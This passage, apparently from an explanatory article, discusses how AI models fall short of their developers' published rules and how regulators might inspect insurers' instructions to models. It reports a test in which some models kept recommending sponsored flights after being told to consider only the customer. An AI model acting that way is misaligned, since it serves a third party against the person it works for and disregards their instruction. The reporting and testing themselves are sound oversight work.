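Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI has published test scenarios and reports that its newer models comply better but don't yet fully match the document. In 2025, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In the flight-booking experiment, some models kept recommending sponsored flights after the researchers told them to consider only the customer.

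Those were general tests and a shopping test, so they don't show how a model would behave on an insurer's helpline. Finding out would require the insurer's instructions to the model, which patients usually can't see. Regulators in California and Texas can already inspect the AI that insurers use to review care, and they could ask for the instructions along with the software.
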